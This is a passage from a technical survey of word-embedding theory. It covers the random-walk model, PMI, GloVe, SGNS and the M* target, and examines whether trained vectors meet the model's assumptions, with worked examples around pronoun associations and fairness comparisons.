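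We can calculate the 1/d part of the error for *cherry* and *pie*. On a sphere, c · x can never exceed the length of x, so very high values are rarer than for a normal variable, and the formula overstates the probability of the pair. If Z(c) is exactly constant and c does not move, the vectors in the table give a PMI of 1.99 instead of the formula's 2.08. The error is modest, but it is larger relative to PMI than to the log probabilities used to calculate it, because most of the squared length cancels in PMI while the errors need not. Arora and colleagues say that the error in PMI could be as large as PMI itself.

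Very common words cause a more serious problem. Suppose that *he* makes up 2% of a text and Z is again 100,000. The formula for log p(w) then requires ‖v(he)‖²/d to be 15.2. An average of the form E[exp X] gets most of its value from X near σ², which here means directions in which c · v(he) is about 15.2. In those directions exp(c · v(he)) is about 4 million, and dividing by Z gives *he* an impossible probability of 40. Z(c) would actually be far above 100,000 there, because it includes the term for *he*, so it can't be replaced by a constant in the directions that contribute most to the average. In general, the calculation fails when a word's probability approaches 1/√Z, which is about 0.3% here.

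The theorem avoids this by keeping κ fixed as the vocabulary grows, so that every word's probability falls towards zero. The probabilities of pronouns, which are the words that fairness rules compare, don't fall this way, so the theorem supports these comparisons less than its general statement suggests. This gap is in the derivation and isn't direct evidence about trained vectors, for which Khalife and colleagues found that the formulas fit frequent words better than rare ones.

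### Wider windows

So far the two words have been adjacent. For a window of q words in all, the pair can occupy any of q(q − 1)/2 pairs of positions. If the topic hardly moves within the window, each pair of positions is about equally likely to contain the two words. The extension of the theorem (Corollary 2.3) therefore adds a constant:

PMI_q(w, w′) = v(w) · v(w′) / d + γ ± O(ε), with γ = log ( q(q − 1)/2 )

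A window of ten words has 45 pairs of positions, so γ is log 45 ≈ 3.81. The error grows with the window because c has more time to move.

The constant depends on how one defines the probability of a pair. Arora and colleagues use the chance of finding the pair somewhere in the window, which for a window of ten is about 45 times the chance of finding it in two given positions. If we divide each pair's count by the total number of pairs, as in the *doctor* example, the total is also 45 times as large, so the constant disappears. Khalife and colleagues overlook this when they treat the constant they found for the same window size, about 0.3, as a discrepancy with the predicted 3.81. They calculated their probabilities as shares of all pairs, for which the model predicts a constant near 0. Either way, the constant cancels when we compare *he* with *she*.

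### A training method from the model

Arora and colleagues also turn the theorem into a way of training vectors. If the walk moves around the sphere fast enough, the counts in a long corpus behave almost like independent draws of pairs with the probabilities p(w, w′). One can then look for the vectors that make the observed counts most probable. Let N(w, w′) be the count of a pair, T the total number of pairs, and

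Δ(w, w′) = log ( T p(w, w′) / N(w, w′) )

the logarithm of the expected count divided by the actual one. The log-likelihood of the corpus is a constant plus the sum of N × Δ. The expected counts and the actual counts both add up to T, so the sum of N × exp(Δ) equals the sum of N. For small Δ, exp(Δ) is about 1 + Δ + Δ²/2. Putting this in shows that the sum of N × Δ is about −½ times the sum of N × Δ², so the most probable vectors are those that minimise the sum of N × Δ². With the theorem's formula for p(w, w′), and with the factor 2d absorbed into the length of the vectors, the objective is the sum over all pairs of

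N(w, w′) × { log N(w, w′) − ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖² − C }²

where C is a constant that training also adjusts. The paper calls this the squared-norm objective, SN for short. In practice it limits the weight N to a maximum such as 100, because this improves results, "possibly because very frequent words such as 'the' do not fit our model". A companion objective fits inner products to PMI directly, but its vectors fit the model less well, and the paper reports its main results for SN.

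The weight N gives more influence to larger counts, which are better guides to the true probability. In independent draws, a count of 40 typically varies by about 6, or 16%, and a count of 10 by about 3, or 32%, so the squared error for the count of 40 should get four times the weight.

The derivation is weaker for pairs that never occur. Their expected counts are above zero, but they drop out of the sum of N × exp(Δ) because N is zero. Arora and colleagues argue that pairs with small counts make up a negligible part of the total. This argument works better for counts of one or two than for zero counts, which fill the large majority of the table. As in GloVe, no term in the objective keeps the fitted probability low for pairs that never occur.

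### GloVe's biases as squared lengths

Expanding the square in SN makes the resemblance to GloVe plain. The model's prediction for log N is

‖v(w)‖² + ‖v(w′)‖² + 2 v(w) · v(w′) + C

and GloVe's is an inner product plus one bias for each word. Pennington and colleagues had included the biases without any theory of their size. In the model the bias of a word is the squared length of its vector, and since squared length follows log frequency, the bias is also the word's log frequency plus a constant. That is the condition under which GloVe's inner products equal PMI up to a constant.

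This is a reason to expect the result that Shi and Liu, and Kenyon-Dean's group, found when they compared GloVe's biases with log frequencies. It doesn't guarantee that result, because GloVe learns each bias as a free parameter and has two vectors per word. Arora and colleagues say that their model also predicts GloVe's weights, but the match is only rough. GloVe weights each word pair by its count raised to the power 3/4, up to a limit, while the model uses the count itself. A count of 40 gets 2.8 times the weight of a count of 10 in GloVe and four times in SN.

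### Why word2vec's other version averages its context

Word2vec also offers a method called CBOW (continuous bag of words), which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors:

p(w | w₁, …, w_k) proportional to exp( v(w) · (v(w₁) + … + v(w_k)) / k )

The model offers a possible reason for averaging the neighbours' vectors. If c stays fixed while the k neighbours are generated, and Z(c) is constant, the probability of these neighbours is proportional to exp( c · (v(w₁) + … + v(w_k)) ). Every direction of c was equally likely beforehand, so the most probable c is the sum of the vectors scaled to length 1, which maximises this inner product (Lemma 3.1 in the paper). Using that estimate of c to predict the next word gives the CBOW formula, except for the scaling.

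Without rescaling, though, the average of four unrelated 300-dimensional vectors of length √300 has length 8.7 instead of the 1 the model requires, which makes the predictions far more extreme. Arora and colleagues say only that people often leave out the rescaling to save computation. The argument also relies on a single best guess of c, although four words leave the topic quite uncertain. It explains the form of CBOW but doesn't show that training CBOW produces the model's vectors.

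### SGNS is matched only by analogy

Arora and colleagues give no derivation for SGNS, the method in Levy and Goldberg's proof. They note that their formula for wider windows and the SGNS formula both have a constant shift, and they call the two "consistent" for that reason. But the constants have different origins. The SGNS constant, log *k*, depends only on the number of noise words, while γ depends on the window and comes from a model without noise words.

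If text follows the random-walk model, there are low-dimensional vectors whose inner products are close to the SGNS target, PMI − log *k*. The model implies that d dimensions are enough to approximate the PMI table. Subtracting log *k* from every entry takes at most one more, which can be done by adding an entry of 1 to every word vector and an entry of −log *k* to every context vector. Training may still produce other vectors, because SGNS weighs errors differently for each pair.

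The model gives every pair of words a probability above zero, so the true PMI is never minus infinity. A zero in the table means only that the pair didn't appear in the sample. But the theorem is about true probabilities, and PMI computed from actual counts adds sampling error.

### Doing without the Gaussian vectors

The assumption that word vectors are random is unrealistic if taken literally. If two words have a scale of 1 and independent random directions in 300 dimensions, their predicted PMI is typically about 1/√300 ≈ 0.06 above or below zero. Nearly all such pairs would co-occur within about 12% of the chance rate, and a pair as closely associated as *doctors* and *nurses* would be practically impossible.

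Arora and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, under which each word has some true vector that need not be random, but the whole set must have two properties. First, Z(c) must be close to a constant for almost all directions c. Second, the singular values of the matrix of word vectors, which measure how far the vectors spread along their main directions, must resemble those of a random matrix. The proof of the PMI formula uses only the first property. In its account of analogies, the paper uses the second to limit the effect of errors.

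These conditions apply to the vectors as a whole, so they allow local structure. Medical words can form a cluster, as long as the vocabulary taken together doesn't favour one direction. We can also check both conditions on trained vectors, which isn't possible for a claim about the distribution they were drawn from. However, the weaker version no longer explains why Z(c) should be constant, and this becomes an assumption about language.

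Khalife and colleagues show that a constant Z(c) doesn't require Gaussian vectors. They prove a similar result for word vectors spread evenly over a cube centred on the origin, with discourse vectors in a thin shell instead of exactly on a sphere. There, the expected value of Z(c) varies by less than 10% between directions. This makes the condition more plausible but less informative, because vectors can meet it even if they have little connection to the random-walk model.

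### Other walks

At about the same time, Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2015), in *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes*, proposed a walk without a topic vector. Their text moves directly from word to word. Each word has a position x(w) in space, and the probability of going from w to w′ is proportional to

exp( −‖x(w) − x(w′)‖² / σ² )

where σ sets how far the walk tends to jump. In a long enough text, log counts therefore reveal the squared *distance* between two words, up to constants that depend on each word. Since −‖x(w) − x(w′)‖² equals 2 x(w) · x(w′) minus the two squared lengths, GloVe can fit this model equally well by letting its biases absorb the squared lengths. SGNS has no biases. To obtain PMI as an inner product there, Hashimoto and colleagues have to assume that a word's squared length follows its log frequency. Arora's group derive that relation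 from their model.

Hashimoto's group point out two defects in their walk over words. The topic of the text is lost whenever the walk reaches a word like *the*, and a frequent word has to lie close to all the others. They fix both by adding a hidden topic that moves through the space and a separate frequency factor for each word. This makes their model similar to that of Arora and colleagues, who see the clearer meaning of a topic vector as an advantage of their own model. The published version of the Hashimoto group's work is *Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces* (2016).

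Several later papers extend the walk over topics. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, draw c from a Gaussian distribution that can favour some directions, and derive that the vector of a word like *tie* is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They also use a variant in which a word can appear regardless of topic:

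p(w | c) = α p(w) + (1 − α) exp( c · v(w) ) / Z(c)

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. This gives very common words another way to be frequent besides having very long vectors, so it may ease the difficulty with *he*, although the simple formula for PMI no longer follows directly. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) lets one word change the probabilities of the next, and carries the lemma about the partition function over to that case. *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Electronic Health Records Data* (2023) applies a discourse model to medical codes in patient records, and proves that PMI calculated from counts approaches the true PMI as the data grow.

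## The third view: limited dimensions make the vectors something other than PMI

Arora and colleagues explain how a PMI table could fit into 300 dimensions, but their explanation holds only if the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. A third group of papers starts, as Levy and Goldberg did, from a training objective and a table of counts, and examines what happens when there are too few dimensions. With 300 dimensions, the inner products can't match PMI for every pair, so training produces a different table. Levy and Goldberg's proof doesn't determine which one, because many low-dimensional tables are close to PMI and the choice between them depends on which errors are weighted most heavily.

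### A vector compresses a whole row

Allen and colleagues look at the rows of the PMI table. The row for *he* lists the PMI of *he* with every possible neighbour, perhaps 50,000 numbers, and v(he) has to represent them all with only 300. If we hold the context vectors fixed and choose v(he) to minimise the sum of squared errors over the row, each entry of v(he) is a weighted sum of all the PMI values in the row, with weights that depend only on the context vectors. In that case, v(he) is a linear projection of the row. SGNS applies the logistic function to the inner product in its objective, so Allen and colleagues call an SGNS vector a *non-linear* projection of its row.

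On this account, the meaning of a word lies in its row as a whole. If we subtract the row for *she* from the row for *he*, the entry for each word c is log ( p(c | he) / p(c | she) ). The entry for *doctor* is the log ratio that a fairness rule needs. The vector v(he) − v(she) is a compressed version of the whole list of these log ratios. Linear projection preserves sums and differences of rows, which is how Allen and colleagues explain analogies such as *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*. But it need not preserve any single entry, including the one for *doctor*.

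The distinction between rows and entries also affects which words are nearest. Allen's group cite an experiment that found the nearest words to *house* in two ways. The nearest words were *mansion*, *farmhouse* and *cottage*, which have similar rows, when word vectors were multiplied with each other. They were *barn*, *residence*, *estate* and *kitchen*, which more often appear near *house*, when word vectors were multiplied with context vectors.

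### An objective simple enough to solve

Allen's account leaves open which projection SGNS arrives at. Karkada and colleagues answered this for a close approximation of SGNS. They replaced the logistic terms in the objective by the first few terms of their Taylor series around zero. For a real pair with inner product x, training tries to make −log σ(x) small, and

−log σ(x) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

For a false pair, the x/2 term changes sign. For a true pair at x = 1, the approximation gives 0.318 and the true value is 0.313. At x = 4 it gives 0.693 and the true value is 0.018, so it works only for small inner products. Karkada's group call the approximation quartic because x is a sum of products of two vector entries, so x² has degree four in those entries.

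In the *doctor* example with one false pair per real pair, *doctor* and *he* form 40 real pairs and an expected 20 false ones. If we drop the constant and double everything, their part of the objective is

40 (x²/4 − x) + 20 (x²/4 + x) = 15x² − 20x = 15 (x − 2/3)² − 20/3

The last step is completing the square, and it shows that the best x is 2/3. The exact objective has its minimum at log 2 = 0.693. For any pair of words the same steps turn the objective into

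¼ G (x − M*)² + a constant

with G = p(w, w′) + p(w) p(w′) and

M*(w, w′) = ( p(w, w′) − p(w) p(w′) ) / ½ ( p(w, w′) + p(w) p(w′) )

M* is the difference between a pair's actual probability and its probability by chance, divided by the average of the two. In this approximation, M* replaces PMI as the training target.

### How M* differs from PMI

Write y for the co-occurrence ratio p(w, w′) / ( p(w) p(w′) ). PMI is log y, and M* is

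f(y) = 2 (y − 1) / (y + 1)

| Co-occurrence ratio | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.667 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.636 |
| 400 | 5.991 | 1.990 |

For ratios between 1/3 and 3, PMI and M* differ by less than 0.1. Karkada's group express the relation as a series, PMI = M* + M*³/12 + M*⁵/80 + …, and the match is so good near zero because the series has no squared term. Further out, M* flattens and stays between −2 and 2. This happens because the approximate curve for a real pair reaches its lowest point at x = 2 and then rises, whereas the true logistic curve keeps falling.

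The flattening affects comparisons between pronouns when their values differ. If two words have the same M* with *doctor*, they also have the same PMI with it, because f is strictly increasing, so a rule that demands exact equality means the same in both. But co-occurrence ratios of 2 and 1 give a difference of 0.667 in M*, while ratios of 20 and 10 give only 0.173, even though the PMI difference is 0.693 in both cases. A word with strong ties to both pronouns would therefore look more balanced in M* than in PMI.

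In this view, the number of noise words also affects the comparison. In the first view, it lowered both of *doctor*'s targets by log *k*, so the difference between them didn't change. Here, with five noise words per real pair, the approximate targets are −0.857 for *he* and −1.333 for *she*, and the difference falls to 0.476.

### The strongest patterns come first

The factor G is still an obstacle because it weights each pair differently, and no efficient method is known for finding the best low-dimensional fit with arbitrary weights. Karkada and colleagues choose training weights that make G the same for all pairs. One option is to multiply the contribution of each pair, real or false, by 1/G. This leaves M* unchanged and reduces the influence of very common words, as subsampling in word2vec is meant to do.

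What remains is ordinary least squares. A symmetric table can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

M*(w, w′) = λ₁ φ₁(w) φ₁(w′) + λ₂ φ₂(w) φ₂(w′) + …

Each φ is an eigenvector of the table, a pattern that gives every word a score, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. A pattern might give high scores to words about government and low scores to words about sport. If the d largest eigenvalues are positive, the best fit with d dimensions keeps their patterns and drops the rest, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. The vector of a word w then has the entries √λ₁ φ₁(w), √λ₂ φ₂(w) and so on up to d, apart from a rotation that doesn't affect inner products.

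Karkada's group also work out the order in which training finds these patterns. If the vectors start out very small, each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve and reaches full strength after a time of about

τ = (1/λ) log ( λ / s² )

where s² is its strength at the start. With s² = 0.01, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 100 needs 0.09 units of time and one with an eigenvalue of 10 needs 0.69, so the vectors acquire one pattern after another. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. For random starting vectors the derivation discards terms that become small, and Karkada's group leave a fully rigorous version to later work.

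Unlike Levy and Goldberg's account, this one predicts that the inner product for a single pair, such as *doctor* and *he*, is the sum of the first d terms at those two words. That sum includes the part of their association that fits patterns many words share. Anything peculiar to the pair is spread over thousands of weak patterns, and the vectors leave out most of them.

### The test on Wikipedia

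Karkada and colleagues tested whether the simplified objective resembles the real one by training 200-dimensional vectors with each on their two billion words of Wikipedia. They also computed vectors without training, from the least-squares fits to M*, to positive PMI and to PMI. The analogy score in the table is the share of questions answered correctly, and the other two columns give the correlation with human ratings of word pairs.

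| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN ratings | WordSim353 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (SGNS) | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified objective | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Fit to M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Fit to positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The analogy test separates the candidates best. The fit to M* comes within two points of word2vec, while positive PMI is far behind. But on the two rating tests, positive PMI does about as well as everything else except plain PMI, so those scores are weak evidence of which table the vectors contain.

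Better evidence comes from the main directions of the trained vectors. The strongest direction in word2vec lies close to *jones*, *scott* and *gary*, the second to *government*, *council* and *national*, and the third to *adjacent*, *located* and *built*. These correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common topics in Wikipedia. The simplified objective produced the same three directions in the same order, and its later directions also matched word2vec's more closely than positive PMI's did. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words no longer formed a recognisable topic in any of the three methods.

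None of this measures how closely individual inner products in word2vec follow M*. The same directions can coexist with substantial errors for particular pairs.

### The trouble with rare pairs

Plain PMI gets only 8.4% of analogies correct, which is surprising given a theory in which PMI is the optimum. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to pairs that co-occur far less often than chance predicts. Least squares gives every cell of the table the same weight. If a pair occurs at a hundredth of the chance rate, its PMI is −4.61, and an inner product of 0 gives a squared error of 4.61² = 21. For *doctor* and *he*, an inner product of 0 gives a squared error of 0.48. The fit therefore uses its few dimensions on pairs that hardly ever occur. In M*, the rare pair has a value of −1.96 and the squared error is 3.8, so it dominates much less.

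Pushing the inner product of such a pair far below zero barely improves the SGNS objective, so training for a finite time ends far from the PMI table. Solving the problem without a limit on dimensions and then compressing the solution can't recover the limited-dimension result.

Allen and colleagues did get good results with PMI, but they entered −1 for every pair that never occurred. That removes the infinities and most of the extreme values, much as M* does by stopping at −2. They fitted 500-dimensional vectors to this table by least squares on text8, a sample of about 17 million words from Wikipedia, and compared them with vectors trained on the SGNS objective. The least-squares vectors scored higher on every test, with 42.5% of analogies correct against 28.3%, and a correlation with similarity ratings of 0.791 against 0.703. Together with the previous result, this suggests that the logarithm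 does little harm as long as something limits its negative values. It is also hard to argue from test scores alone that M* is *the* table behind the vectors, since a PMI table with limited negative values can do well too.

### Where the proof stops

The exact solution requires the special weights. Karkada and colleagues argue that word2vec's usual settings come fairly close to them, but the usual distribution of noise words treats central words and neighbours differently, while the proof assumes they are treated the same. When they tested the two simplifications separately on a smaller corpus, the quartic approximation hardly changed how the patterns grew, but the special weights accounted for the clean steps. In word2vec, the patterns mix somewhat. Vectors trained with the logistic objective also kept growing late in training, while the quartic objective limited their growth, so M* may describe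 word2vec less well after very long training. Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe.

The proof also assumes that each word has a single vector, used both as word and as context. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to separate word and context vectors, under a special choice of starting values. Word and context vectors then differ in sign along every pattern with a negative eigenvalue. The product v(w) · u(w′) still approximates M*, but the product of two *word* vectors approximates a different table, in which all the negative eigenvalues are made positive.

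The effect can be large enough to hide an association completely. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, which co-occur with each other three times as often as chance predicts and with themselves at the chance rate. M* is 1 for the mixed pair and 0 for each word with itself, and the eigenvalues of this table are 1 and −1. Making both eigenvalues positive gives a table with 0 for the mixed pair and 1 for each word with itself. The two word vectors are then at right angles, so their inner product shows no association. About half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table are negative, but we can't infer from this how many of the large ones are. Discarding the context vectors and comparing *doctor* with *he* through word vectors alone adds this error to the others.

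### Words as bundles of attributes

The theory of M* applies to any table of counts, so it doesn't explain why a few hundred patterns capture so much of real text. Arora's group looked for the reason in how people write. Two later papers do the same but make different assumptions about the hidden structure.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. Each attribute changes the co-occurrence ratio of two words independently of the others. In the simplest version it multiplies the ratio by 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and by 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. With an invented strength of 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, the ratios are:

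| | *king* | *queen* | *man* | *woman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| *man* | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| *queen* | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| *woman* | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Dividing the row for *king* by the row for *man* gives 4, 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing the row for *queen* by the row for *woman* gives the same four numbers, so the two differences between the logarithms of the rows are equal and the analogy holds exactly.

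Taking logarithms also turns the product over attributes into a sum, with one term per attribute and a constant. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, but their PMI table has rank at most d + 1. For example, eight attributes give 256 words, and nine dimensions reproduce their PMI table exactly. This favours PMI over M*, which agrees with the logarithm only when associations are weak and so would turn the product into a sum only approximately.

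Real vocabularies don't contain every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. Korchinski and colleagues show that the main patterns remain despite both problems, because their eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, while those of random noise grow only with the square root of that number. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked well after they had removed 85% of the words and added noise to the rest. Using too many dimensions makes analogies less accurate, since the extra dimensions mostly reproduce the noise.

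The same reasoning explains why analogies between masculine and feminine words persist even if one removes every sentence that contains both members of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*. In the attribute model, removing those sentences changes only one cell in each row, and all the other cells still reflect the difference between masculine and feminine. When Korchinski's group erased the entries for the pairs in each family of analogies from a Wikipedia PMI table, accuracy fell only slightly.

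*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the list of attributes with a tree of categories and finds that M* falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in the tree.

### Months without their co-occurrences

Some properties of words are continuous, and the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues deals with these. Its main example is the time of year. Let t be a hidden season, equally likely to be any point in the year, and let each word i have its own peak season tᵢ. The probability of the word in season t is

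p(i | t) = p(i) ( 1 + g(t − tᵢ) )

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. *Ski* has its peak in winter and *beach* in summer. If two words occur independently once we know the season, averaging over t gives

p(i, j) = p(i) p(j) ( 1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ) )

where K is the average of g(t − tᵢ) g(t − tⱼ). If g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, K is a cosine wave of height 0.32. Two words with the same peak then co-occur at 1.32 times the chance rate, and two words half a year apart at 0.68 times. PMI depends only on the interval between the peaks.

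The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves over the year, and the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first sine and cosine together place the months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada's group found this circle in vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They also found that the years 1700 to 2020 form a curve with small kinks at the two world wars. They computed these vectors by factorising M*, so the result is more direct evidence about the structure of the counts than about trained word2vec.

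They then took the months' co-occurrences with one another out of the data. The paper describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the experiment itself, Karkada and colleagues edited the table: they set the 144 entries for pairs of months to the chance rate, which makes both PMI and M* zero there, and left the months' counts with all other words alone. Deleting actual sentences would have disturbed those counts as well. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Their inner products, after centring, closely matched the co-occurrence values that the edit had erased. (*May* was left out when choosing the axes, because its other meaning distorts its vector.)

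The missing information could be recovered from the other words. *December* and *January* both occur near *ski*, and *August* and *July* both occur near *beach*. Even a table of just the 12 months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not help. The more seasonal words the table contained, the smaller the error.

This explanation depends on the limit on dimensions. With enough dimensions, the vectors would reproduce the edited zeros exactly, and the circle would have to have another source. With 1,000, changing 144 cells is too small an edit to disturb the strongest patterns, so the vectors fill in those cells with the values the patterns imply.

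So an inner product can be far from the PMI of its own pair for a systematic reason. This may even help when a corpus happens to contain, say, ten pairs of *doctor* and *she* where fifteen would be typical, because evidence from thousands of related words may give a better estimate than the count. But the vectors can also encode an association that the corpus doesn't contain. If *doctor* and *he* behave like the months, rewriting every sentence that contains both words would change the probabilities but barely change the vectors.

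Similar shapes appear in language models. Karkada's group gave Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and its internal vectors formed the same circle. With that context, *May* moved back towards its proper place. Vectors for US states also varied with location in similar ways in Wikipedia word vectors, Gemma and a related model that represents whole texts. This is evidence that pair counts shape what larger models learn, but it doesn't show that their inner products measure PMI. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) argues that training to predict the next word factorises a different table, which records only whether a word ever follows a given context.

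### What remains of the random walk

The seasonal model repeats the central step of Arora's derivation, in which averaging over a hidden variable produces the association between two words. In both theories, a few hidden properties affect many words, which is why a few hundred dimensions can capture much of the association between words.

The later papers drop most of the other assumptions. The season multiplies a word's ordinary frequency, so the model needs no partition function, and a common word doesn't need a long vector. This avoids the random-walk model's problem with *he*, whose high frequency required extreme inner products. The later papers also drop isotropy. Korchinski and colleagues point out that perfectly symmetric vectors would give the PMI table d equal eigenvalues, whereas the real eigenvalues cover a broad range. They also find it unlikely that the shape of the space of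 meanings is unrelated to attributes such as gender, because the strongest patterns in real tables align with such attributes.

But Arora's assumptions led to a bound on the error for each pair of words, and the newer theory gives no such bound. The fit to M* minimises the total squared error over a table that has 100 million cells for 10,000 words. That total can be small even when the error for a single pair, such as *doctor* and *he*, is large.

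## Do trained vectors satisfy the assumptions of the random-walk model?

The random-walk derivation bounds the error for each pair of words only if its assumptions hold. The assumptions about the walk are hard to check because nobody can observe a discourse vector. Allen's *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) counts uniform coverage of the sphere among the model's "strong and unexplained assumptions". The assumptions about word vectors are easier to test, since anyone with a trained set can compute its partition function and vector lengths. Arora's group did this for their own vectors and found good agreement, but two papers from 2017 were less favourable.

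### The partition function in random directions

Arora and colleagues trained vectors with their squared-norm objective on about 3 billion words of English Wikipedia. They used ten neighbours on each side and the 68,430 words that occurred at least 1,000 times. They then computed Z(c) for 1,000 random directions of c, and most of the values were within 10% of their mean. Z(c) was also close to its mean for word2vec and GloVe vectors, especially GloVe and CBOW.

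This result depends on the length of c. Doubling c and halving every word vector leaves all the inner products unchanged, so Arora's group had to choose a length. They set the length of c times the average length of a word vector to 4, which they thought gave a reasonable fit to the range of word frequencies. With 300 dimensions, c · v(w) is then typically about 0.23 above or below zero for a word unrelated to c, so its exponential is typically between 0.79 and 1.26. A sum of 68,430 such numbers will be fairly constant. If the vectors had been independent Gaussian draws, Z(c) would have varied by only about 0.1%. The observed variation is small, but dozens of times larger than the model predicts.

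### A direction that all words share

Most of the extra variation probably comes from the average of the vectors. If word vectors favoured no direction, they would nearly cancel when averaged over the vocabulary, and the average of Arora's vectors would have a length of about 0.01. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) measured a length of 0.70, and they found a substantial average in every set of vectors they examined.

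We write μ for this average. Since c · v(w) is the sum of c · μ and c · (v(w) − μ), every term of Z(c) contains the factor exp(c · μ). The last column of the table shows an estimate, based on Mu and Viswanath's measurements, of how much this factor changes Z(c) when c points in a random direction and has the length Arora's group chose.

| Vectors | Average length | Length of μ | Ratio | Typical change in Z(c) |
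|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora's group, Wikipedia | 2.27 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 7% |
| GloVe, web text | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.38 | 9% |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 12% |

A typical change of 7% is about what one would expect if most values of Z(c) are within 10% of the mean.

For Arora et al.'s own vectors, the theory also determines how long c should have been in the test. The squared-norm objective fits ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖² to log counts without dividing by 2d, so the trained vectors are the theory's vectors divided by √600, or about 24.5. A discourse vector of length 1 in the theory therefore corresponds to one of length 24.5 for the trained vectors, but the test used a length of 4/2.27 = 1.76. At the longer length, μ alone would typically make Z(c) larger or smaller by a factor of 2.7. So the test doesn't show that the partition function is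 constant at the scale required for the PMI formula.

A shared average need not harm the model itself. Subtracting μ from every word vector divides the numerator and denominator of p(w | c) by the same factor, so the distribution of text, and therefore the PMI, stays the same. But the formula gives different PMI values for the original and centred vectors. For Arora's vectors, these values differ by 2‖μ‖² = 0.98 on average over all pairs. The centred vectors are the better choice because centring removes one source of variation in Z(c).

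But centring doesn't make the vectors isotropic. Mu and Viswanath found that centred vectors still vary far more along about ten of the 300 directions than along the rest. They computed Z(c) for unit vectors c along the main directions of each set of vectors, and divided the smallest value by the largest. The ratio was 0.7 for word2vec vectors trained on Google News and 0.065 for GloVe, so Z(c) varied about 15-fold in GloVe. Part of the gap is due to scale, since the GloVe vectors are four times as long. But the result also explains how GloVe could do well in Arora's test. In 300 dimensions a random direction is almost never close to any particular one, so 1,000 random draws can easily miss the few directions where Z(c) is far from its mean.

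More recent theory also predicts that directions differ in strength. In Karkada and colleagues' solution for simplified SGNS, training gives each main direction a strength equal to the corresponding eigenvalue of M*, and these eigenvalues differ widely.

### Why SGNS vectors point the same way

The skip-gram vectors have the largest mean in the table relative to their length. *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) found that SGNS word vectors lie in a narrow cone and that the context vectors point in the opposite direction. Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors on a Wikipedia corpus with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words, then took 100 words from each of four frequency bands. All 400 word vectors had a large positive inner product with their mean, while the context vectors had a negative inner product with it. In GloVe, by contrast,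 rare and common words were on opposite sides, and each word's context vector was roughly a noisy copy of its word vector.

Mimno and Thompson attribute the cone to the noise words. When training starts, all inner products are near zero, so the program gives every pair about a 0.5 probability of being real. Each real pair pulls a word vector towards one context vector, while *k* false pairs push it away from *k* others about equally hard, so training first drives the two sets of vectors apart. When Mimno and Thompson raised *k* from 1 to 15, the word vectors' average inner product with their mean increased, and ten random starts for each value gave nearly identical results. Changing the window size or the number of dimensions had less effect.

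The first view offers a complementary explanation for the common direction in SGNS vectors. The SGNS target is PMI minus log *k*, which lowers every inner product by the same amount. Training can achieve this along a single direction by giving every word vector a component *a* and every context vector a component −*a*, where *a*² = log *k*. The common direction may therefore reflect the choice of *k* more than any property of the text.

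Subtracting the mean from the word vectors has little effect on their language test scores. When Mimno and Thompson did this, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on one test and fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on another. Such scores are therefore a poor guide to whether the vectors meet the assumptions of the random-walk model.

### What the singular values leave out

The weaker version of Arora's assumptions requires a nearly constant Z(c) and singular values like those of a random matrix. Arora's group tested the second condition by dividing the root mean square of the singular values by the smallest one. For their own vectors, these were 34.3 and 11, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio was also 3.1 for skip-gram, 1.4 for GloVe and 10.1 for CBOW. They describe all four ratios as small constants.

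This test can easily miss a dominant direction. Suppose that 299 singular values are 1 and the last is 10. The quadratic mean is 1.15, so the set passes almost perfectly, even though one direction is ten times as strong as any other. Mu and Viswanath object that the proof of the PMI formula requires the *largest* singular value to be close to the smallest, so Arora's ratio is not enough to support it.

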